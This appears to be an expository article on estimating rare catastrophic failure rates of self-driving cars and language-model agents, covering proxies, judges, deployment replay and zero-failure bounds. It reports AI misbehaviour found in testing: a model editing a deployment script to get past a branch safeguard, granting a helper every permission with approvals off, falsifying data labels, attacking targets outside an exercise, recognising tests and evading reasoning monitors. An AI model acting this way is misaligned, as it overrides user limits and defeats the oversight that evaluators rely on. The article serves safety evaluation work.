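# Estimating the rate of rare catastrophic failures when the true cost cannot be measured

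## What a tail rate is and why the true cost is often missing

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that estimates how often something happens when it happens too rarely to count. Engineers have used one of its methods to study the reliability of structures for more than two decades, according to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), and the field also has uses in finance and manufacturing. Its application to machine learning is newer. The aim there is to estimate how often a trained system, such as the software that drives a car or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, will do something disastrous once a great many people use it. Ordinary testing measures typical performance, which gives little information about an event that occurs once in a million uses. Estimating the rate is even harder when nobody can say for certain whether the event occurred.

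### The tail rate

A policy is a trained system seen as a rule that turns situations into actions or outputs. Each time someone uses it, a situation arises, the policy acts and an outcome follows. The true cost of that outcome, written C, is the harm it really does. Somebody has to choose a threshold c*, the point at which harm counts as catastrophic, and a catastrophic failure is then any outcome whose true cost reaches it. The tail rate is the probability of such a failure per unit of use:

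p = P(C ≥ c*)

For a self-driving car, the unit can be a mile. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Any policy with a failure rate above one in 100 million per mile then does more harm than good, and the company should not deploy it. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026. Per million miles, it reports 0.67 crashes with any injury, 0.29 in which an airbag went off and 0.01 with a serious injury or death. Moving c* from any injury to serious injury therefore lowers p by a factor of about sixty. The lowest rate equals the imagined company's limit, though Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault, and it is based on roughly three crashes.

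The language model example is an agent that maintains a company's software. The unit is one task, and the catastrophic failure is a run that deletes the production database, the live copy that customers depend on. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the rare runs that can do irreversible harm.

Chance enters both examples in two places, one of which is the situation. The input distribution is how often each situation or query arises in the use that the claim is about, and p can change a great deal with it even if the policy stays the same. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, for example, is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. For a chatbot, p depends heavily on the share of users who are trying to make it misbehave, which Wang and colleagues make an explicit parameter in their model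 of a user population.

The other place is the policy's own behaviour. A language model normally picks each next word at random from a set of weighted options, so the same request can produce a harmless run one time and a ruinous one the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the failure on a single try, and the tail rate is the average elicitation probability over the input distribution. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single try can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always took its most probable next word, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

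### Why small rates matter

The expected number of failures is the tail rate times the number of uses. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day. ChatGPT had passed that volume by mid-2025, when people were sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. It has since reached 1.2 billion active users, by OpenAI's count in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Yang and colleagues argue that with more than a billion people running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure would occur many times.

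The product is only an average. Failures with a common cause, such as a software update that causes errors in every database agent in the same week, may arrive together after a long period without any. Testing also involves far fewer tasks than actual use. A tester who runs a policy on 10,000 tasks, when it fails once in a million, has a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

### How the true cost goes missing

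The definition of p assumes that someone can determine C from an outcome. That may be nearly true for a deleted database. In many other cases the tester can't determine C, for one of four reasons, and what the tester can still use depends on the reason.

Labeling may require scarce experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for that work. A random sample of 1,800 messages would contain, on average, fewer than one with those signs, so the review had to concentrate on serious cases. OpenAI's automated tests also use conversations chosen for difficulty, and the company warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the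 time. Testers therefore have a small set of imperfect expert labels and, usually, a cheap automatic rater to check against them.

Harm can also come later, or somewhere the tester cannot see. Waymo takes its serious-injury labels from police reports, which it has to request, and marks a case "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. The American road safety regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes among human drivers are never reported to the police. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversations, where danger may become clear only across several separate chats because the later one looks harmless by itself. In these cases, the tester works from early signs. After a collision, Waymo can use its own sensors to estimate Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed and direction. It is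 among the best predictors of injury when two vehicles collide, but Waymo's published Delta-V figures leave out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who have no car body around them. For the database agent, an early sign might be a delete command that a permissions check blocked.

Sometimes nobody can write the cost down in full. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the premise that human preferences are "too complex to codify". One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Both can be measured, but a utility also cares about many other things. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a stand-in tends to bring about catastrophe,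 unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their theorem concerns agents that optimise the stand-in, and the problem is less severe for a tester who only measures with one. It is worse if the developers trained the policy on the same stand-in, because training has then already pushed the policy towards outcomes that score well, including those that score well by mistake. The tester's stand-in is a list of written rules, or a model of severity fitted to people's choices between outcomes.

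Lastly, the policy's own behaviour may conceal the harm. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm. A system with hostile aims might behave well whenever it suspects a test, or choose harmful actions that look benign to the checker. The research group's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model as the checker and give it advantages such as more time to think and the ability to question the stronger model. If the checker has some small chance of recognising each catastrophic action, the measured rate will be a poor approximation of the true one, but it may still distinguish a hostile system from a benign one. If the checker has no chance of recognising certain actions, and the stronger model can tell which, the measured rate for those actions is zero whatever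 the true rate is. The group hopes that a deceptive system will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its rate of catastrophic behaviour under test should exceed that of a benign system, if anybody can measure rates so low. Until then, testers do not know how good their checker is, which gives them a reason to examine the model's internals.

### Proxies, judges and cost models

A proxy is any measurable stand-in for the true cost. A judge is a proxy, often a language model, that classifies each outcome as a failure or not. A cost model is a proxy, learned from data, that gives each outcome a numerical severity. A cut-off can turn graded scores into a judge's yes-or-no labels. For example, Angell and colleagues used a judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

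Two numbers describe a judge's quality. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outcomes it flags. When failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the real failures flagged. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a test with 99 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag about a hundred healthy people for every sick one.

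A task can also be a proxy. Researchers cannot ethically have people carry out a dangerous task to learn how much an AI system helps them, so they substitute a safe task that resembles it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on the substitute does not always predict what happens in real decisions, and proposes that researchers first show that the substitute predicts results on similar tasks. One proxy can also depend on another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which developers reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a score. Only 38 percent of the reviewed benchmarks explicitly grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or societal standard.

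Medical trials often measure something quick, such as blood pressure, in place of survival, and medicine has a rule for when such a proxy is valid. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to AI, where a proxy supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population the claim is about. For a tail rate, the catastrophic cases matter most, and a judge that agrees with experts on ordinary conversations may still misread the worst ones. Checking whether the proxy predicts the true cost in those cases requires some measurement of that cost. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines divergence between proxy and target as a case where the proxy improves while a separate measurement of the target stalls, worsens or remains uncertain, and notes that nobody can identify divergence from the proxy alone. A tester with no true labels therefore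 has to assume that the proxy predicts the true cost.

### Where the number can go wrong

A reported tail rate can mislead because the tester drew too few samples, because the proxy is wrong, or because the test inputs differ from real use. These errors add up, and each needs a different remedy.

Having too few samples is the most familiar problem and the easiest to quantify. If a tester runs the policy n times and counts failures, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where p is the true failure rate. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a typical error of 10 percent takes about ten million runs, the figure Wang and colleagues give. With too few samples, testers can even rank models in the wrong order. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, a Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed at about a thousand samples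 per request.

More runs do not correct the errors of a wrong proxy. If a judge misses half of all real failures and raises no false alarms, the estimate converges to half the true rate as the number of runs grows.

More runs also don't help when the test inputs are unlike real use. In the benchmark review, 68 percent of the benchmarks covered rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges, whereas a database agent works through many steps. Angell and colleagues report that even innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Waymo has the same problem when it compares its cars with human drivers, so it adjusts the human crash rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

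A 95 percent confidence interval, as testers usually compute it, accounts only for sampling error. Waymo publishes such intervals for its crash rates, but says it is not straightforward to compute one for its correction for unreported crashes by human drivers.

### Estimates, upper bounds and found examples

An estimate is a best guess at p. Uesato and colleagues call a method successful if, with high probability, its estimate falls within a chosen factor of p, such as between half and twice p. A factor of two is often accurate enough when the alternatives span several powers of ten.

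An upper bound is a value that p stays below at a stated confidence, usually 95 percent, if the assumptions hold. A tester can give one even after seeing no failures, because such a result rules out high rates, though it cannot show that the rate is zero. Wang and colleagues instead prove a one-sided bound, which limits only how far their estimate can rise above the true probability. This protects against a false alarm about the policy, but someone deciding on a release mostly worries about an estimate that is too low.

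A found example is a single input or run on which the policy fails. It proves that the failure is possible and gives engineers something to repair. Uesato and colleagues treat the search for such examples as a separate problem from estimating risk. Yang and colleagues explain that the two differ because an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. Suppose a tester finds a strange instruction that makes the agent delete the database every time. p may still be tiny if no customer ever writes anything like it, but it may be large if a common backup script contains it.

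### The families of method

- Direct testing, also called naive Monte Carlo, runs the policy on inputs from the input distribution and counts the failures.
- Judge correction uses a small set of trusted labels to adjust a judge's count for misses and false alarms.
- Importance sampling draws from a proposal, a distribution chosen to produce failures more often than normal use does, and reweights each sample to undo the change.
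- Splitting, or subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps, so that five steps of one in ten make up an event of one in 100,000.
- Adversarial search looks for failing situations on purpose, often with an optimiser or a second model to propose them.
- Extreme value theory fits a curve to the worst scores in a sample and extends it to scores that nobody has yet seen.
- Methods that use a model's internals work from the network's weights and activations, and try to estimate the chance of failure without first finding an input that causes one.

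## Stating the claim, with its failure, its unit and its inputs

Each of these methods estimates the probability of some event, so somebody first has to write down which event. Suppose a company announces that its database agent is safe for production use. No test result could contradict this, because the company has not said what counts as unsafe, how much use it has in mind or what customers will ask for. It could instead write:

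> When version 3 of the agent runs with the permissions check on and nobody approving individual commands, fewer than 1 in 100,000 customer tasks lead within a week to a loss of live data that we cannot restore within a day. We state this at 95 percent confidence, for the mix of tasks customers submitted in the four weeks before the test.

### The parts of the claim

The wording of the event can change the rate more than a new model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes how OpenAI had a language model grade Astra's conduct on 54,218 internal coding tasks, on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra reached severity 3 on 0.063 percent of the tasks and severity 1 or 2 on 13.62 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6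 Sol, reached severity 3 on 0.135 percent. Counting severity 1 and 2 as failures too would therefore raise Astra's rate about two hundredfold, whereas the change from Sol to Astra only roughly halved the severity 3 rate.

The permissions check belongs in the claim because a model alone and a model behind safeguards fail at different rates. OpenAI runs its difficult-prompt tests without the system-level safeguards, so they give a rate for the model alone. That rate can be multiplied by the share of bad actions that a safeguard lets through, but only if the safeguard lets through the same share of the actions this model takes when it fails. One of Astra's severity 3 cases suggests that it may not. A user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to permit an exception and tried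 again.

The mix of tasks matters because the tail rate is a weighted average. If tasks of kind k make up a share w_k of use and fail at rate p_k, then

p = Σ w_k p_k

Suppose the agent fails once in 10,000 database migrations and once in a million other tasks. If migrations make up 1 percent of tasks, p is about 2 in a million. If they grow to 5 percent, p rises to about 6 in a million, even though the agent hasn't changed. The company's claim includes dates because the mix of tasks can change over time.

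The confidence level describes the procedure that produced the bound. If its assumptions hold, a procedure with 95 percent confidence gives a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty. A company that publishes twenty such bounds should be prepared for one of them to be too low.

### From one answer to a 200-step task

The unit should match the way the harm happens. A single query is a suitable unit when one answer can do the harm, such as by giving instructions for a weapon. A conversation is better when the harm builds up over many messages, as when a chatbot reinforces a user's delusion. The right unit is the task for agents and the mile for cars. Problems arise when a tester measures in one unit and the company makes its claim in another.

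Let q be the average probability that one step of the database agent causes the failure. If the steps fail independently, a task of 200 steps fails with probability

p_task = 1 − (1 − q)^200

which is close to 200q when q is small.

| Rate per step | Rate per 200-step task, independent steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100,000 |

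An agent that fails once in a million steps misses the company's claim by a factor of twenty, even though that rate sounds better than the claim requires.

Steps are seldom independent. An agent that has misread a customer's setup will probably repeat the same mistake within a task, so its failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. For 200-step tasks with a per-step failure rate of q, the task failure rate lies between q and 200q, however the steps depend on each other. It is 200q when no task contains more than one failing step, and q when every task that fails does so at every step. A tester who has only per-step data should use 200q.

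Even that is too low if no single step contains the harm. Another of Astra's severity 3 cases began when a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the repairs once certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its connected systems, turned off approval for individual actions and put it on a schedule. Any damage would come from a later run of the helper, so a judge who reads one step at a time may pass every step. For agents, measuring whole tasks is safer, although each measurement then takes 200 steps.

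### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Testers can write their inputs by hand, have a model write them, or search the logs for requests that caused trouble before. All three are good ways to find failures, but none shows how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Rewording a request can also change its chance of failure by orders of magnitude, so a plausible imitation of what users write may not be good enough for estimating the failure rate. The natural remedy is a random sample of real use, which is unavailable before release because the model has no users yet.

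In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave by testing it on conversations users had with the previous model. They call the method Deployment Simulation. They draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message (the prefix), and discard the rest. The new model then writes the next reply. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, labels that reply, and the share of flagged replies is the forecast. After the release, the team runs the same judge on real traffic and compares the result with the forecast.

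The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI first removed account identifiers and identifiable information automatically. It used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from outside developers' software and anything with a file attached. The forecasts apply to that slice of ChatGPT traffic. They cover 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or extremism, and nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's output. The unit is one reply. These failures are uncommon but hardly catastrophic, and their rates in GPT-5.4's real traffic ran from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

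### How close the forecasts came

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing tool for this is a set of challenging prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with Deployment Simulation on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, for 27 cases in all. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 (92 percent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent). Over all 27 cases, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

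Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model failed any of the extremist-content prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Even challenging prompts can be too easy to detect a change in failures this rare. However, there are only 13 cases, and the advantage shrinks considerably when small changes are included.

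The size of the errors matters more for a tail rate. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Errors in the tail can be "roughly 10x larger", according to the announcement. In the paper, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2.

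Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, which is less reassuring than the median. Anyone who used such a forecast to support a release would want a margin for underestimation.

On average, the method also scored no better than a baseline that assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It came closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it came closer in 8. A developer most wants to know about these categories, but learns which ones they are only after the release. The forecasts were also not strictly made in advance, because the team improved its pipeline after GPT-5.4 came out. It froze the new forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

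To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic. Because these inputs matched real use, any remaining gap had to come from the replay itself, for instance from tools that behaved differently. Most of the large errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error from the change in inputs would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but it applies to successive chat models that people used in much the same way. Rates often varied more from week to week within a single release than between models, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues now suspect that the most recent traffic makes the best sample.

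All these comparisons are between the same judge's flags before and after release, so they cannot reveal failures that the judge misses both times.

OpenAI says the method can resolve events as rare as 1 in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet has to be more common than that, because somebody must notice it first. The team assumed that its audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 should appear about twenty times in that many conversations, and has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such unknown behaviours, the total chance of missing any of them is at most 5 percent. The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new misbehaviour. The one known success for this type of audit is on the simulated release of GPT-5.1, where it would have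 caught calculator hacking, which was new at the time.

The database company's 1 in 100,000 is just inside the limit for known failures.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside testers do not have ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the flag rates in 19 categories with those in real traffic.

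Ninety-five percent of the predictions fell within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If a replay of WildChat gives 1 in 10,000, the real rate could easily be anything from 1 in 900 to 1 in 110,000. This is precise enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but hardly enough to support a bound. With 100,000 conversations, a single flag gives a measured rate of 0.001 percent, and a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003 percent to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once.

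Two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 percent are just a greeting. The errors were worst where use has changed most, in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as false reports of finished work. Multiplicative errors in those categories averaged about 37 times those in the rest. Since so few predictions were off by more than a factor of 11, a few very large errors presumably account for that average. An outside tester of the database agent still could not know in advance whether a prediction was one of them.

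### When the model recognises the test

So far the inputs have been the only difference between test and use. A model that can tell a test from real use adds another, because it may behave differently on the same request. Suppose it never fails when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If r is the share of its would-be failures in which it recognises the test, then

p_test = (1 − r) × p_use

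Recognition is unlikely to be random, because the situations that lead a model to cause a catastrophe are the ones that look most like something a tester would invent. A model that recognises few tests overall might still recognise 99 percent of those it would have failed, and the measured rate would then be a hundredth of the true one. If recognition were random, the error would be limited. With r at one half, for example, the measured rate would be half the true one.

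Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being evaluated. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test. They also looked for "metagaming", a term OpenAI borrowed from tabletop games to describe reasoning about graders or oversight that are not part of the task.

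| | Real use | Replayed use | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The tests for scheming are meant to provoke deception and sabotage, and those for reward hacking tempt the model to cheat for a score. Most of the conventional tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations raised no more suspicion than real ones, which is the best argument for the method. This does not quite show that a model cannot tell them apart, because the separate copy never saw a real and a replayed version side by side.

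OpenAI made that comparison for coding agents, where another language model has to imitate the tools. Shown GPT-6 Astra's replayed run beside the original, a judge picked the replay as the real one 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, against 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. After removing every task on which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, OpenAI still found about 57 percent fewer severity 3 flags for Astra than for Sol, compared with 53 percent before. The ranking of the two models therefore seems fairly safe. The absolute rate is less safe, because the remaining tasks may include some where a model recognised the test without writing so. Astra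 is also much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When told to shape reasoning of around a thousand tokens (word fragments) in a particular way, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, against 16.1 percent for Sol.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, ran Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs. Across Apollo's tests, Astra also voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it had to think. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, so the 17 runs don't give the usable estimate of a fairly rare failure that they ordinarily would.

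A model's recognition that it is being tested can also raise the measured failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it is right about that, the 12 percent rate is a poor guide to its behavior in real use. The institute is wary of this explanation because, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers overstepped after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated.

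Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He expects future versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes its approach. That is an extrapolation, but testers who rely on a model's stated reasoning to tell whether it noticed a test have less evidence with each release.

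### What old traffic cannot contain

People will do things with a new model that they never tried with the old one. Let ε be the share of real use that is of a kind absent from the test. The test gives no information about that share, and in the worst case all of it fails:

p_use ≤ (1 − ε) × p_test + ε

If one task in a thousand is of a new kind, replays alone cannot rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, however many are run, because every new task might fail. That is unlikely, but a company that wants to claim a rate of 1 in 100,000 still has to argue separately that the new uses are safe enough. This argument is weakest when the release adds a tool or an ability that earlier users did not have.

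Adversaries are a special case of new use because they adapt. Replayed conversations don't capture this, since somebody wrote the hostile messages for the old model and nobody revises them after reading the new model's replies. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. At that rate, an attacker with 500 independent tries would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The sensible unit for a claim about attackers is therefore an attacker with a stated number of attempts. OpenAI uses such a unit in its tests with attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, where the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt.

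Long agent runs are the hardest to replay. Deployment Simulation regenerates only one turn, and Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from regenerating several turns in early experiments. But a single agent turn can include hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, databases and websites. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the tester wants to forecast, so a language model simulates the tools' responses. In a trial with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, a judge comparing real and simulated runs initially mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent once the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

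The original run helps least when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. If the new model deletes a database that the old one left alone, for example, the simulator has no record of what happened next. It has to predict whether the command would have worked, whether a backup existed and what the model would have found when it looked again.

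## Bounding a rate from tests that show no failures

Suppose the company runs version 3 of its database agent on a random sample of 300,000 recent customer tasks, and the agent loses no data in any of them. This is the best result direct testing can give, and the company can use it to calculate how high the failure rate might still be. Assume for now that every outcome was labelled correctly, an assumption we will revisit because judges make mistakes.

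### The rule of three

If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance that n tasks all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier the agent must have been. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

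p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 300,000 tasks with no failures, it gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, the figure the company wants to claim. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent changes the 3 to 4.6, which requires about 1.5 times as many tasks for the same bound, whereas a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many.

If the agent fails k times, the tester looks for the p at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5 percent chance:

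Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tasks fail. The solution is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. For small p, it is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. Software often reports the two-sided version, which allows 2.5 percent for error at each end and gives 3.7/n after no failures, so two testers with the same data can publish different bounds. Waymo's roughly three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles give a one-sided bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles, almost three times the measured rate.

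| Claim | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million |
| Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 474 million | 775 million |

If a database task takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent working in parallel would finish 30,000 tasks in five hours, 3 million in three weeks and 300 million in nearly six years.

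The first column is a minimum, and a good agent can easily fail the zero-failure test. An agent whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74 percent chance. A tester who doesn't expect the agent's rate to be far below the limit should plan a test that allows some failures.

Short tests can miss rare failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing over 300,000 episodes, and the finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on 300,000 random episodes would still have a 6.5 percent chance of producing no falls. A different sampling method can find such falls in far fewer episodes.

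### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

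The required mileage grows quickly once deaths occur. Estimating that rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, if the company wants an 80 percent chance of showing it when it is true. A company could drive enough miles to test for more common events. A zero-failure test takes 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before release.

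A decade later, Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles without a driver. This does not refute the study, because Waymo drove those miles after deciding that its cars could do without a driver. For most other operators, outsiders cannot find the mileage to use as n. IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers, reports that these companies publish little or no mileage and that no national rule requires them to.

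### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem earlier, at much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure would still be very weak evidence about the rate.

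Some engineers hoped to extrapolate from the progress of debugging, but this can still require impractically long tests. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

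Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. Testers of a language model agent have a similar advantage when they can run thousands of copies at once. However, Butler and Finelli point out that somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

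Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the unknown failure rate and updates them on the evidence. For an observer who starts with as little belief as possible, a system that has run for t hours without failure has even odds of running another t hours. This observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to believe that the median time to failure is a billion hours. An observer with only 1,000 test hours can conclude that the median is a million hours only by believing it before the test.

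Later readers often said the paper had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied that they had set no such limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap simulation had since made much longer tests feasible. They thought the remaining doubt was now about the test equipment and the check on each answer.

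### Starting from a prior belief

A tester who wants to claim an upper bound below 3/n after n clean runs needs other evidence. A Bayesian analysis puts this evidence into the prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates before the test. Updating the prior with the test results gives the posterior, which the tester can use to calculate the probability that the rate is below a given bound. The 95 percent in the rule of three is instead how often the procedure would give a correct bound over repeated tests.

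A full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, including ranges nobody knows anything about. When the data contain few or no failures, these arbitrary probabilities can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less information from the tester. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the tester states a goal ε and a confidence θ that the policy meets it. The tester also states a lower bound on the failure rate, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

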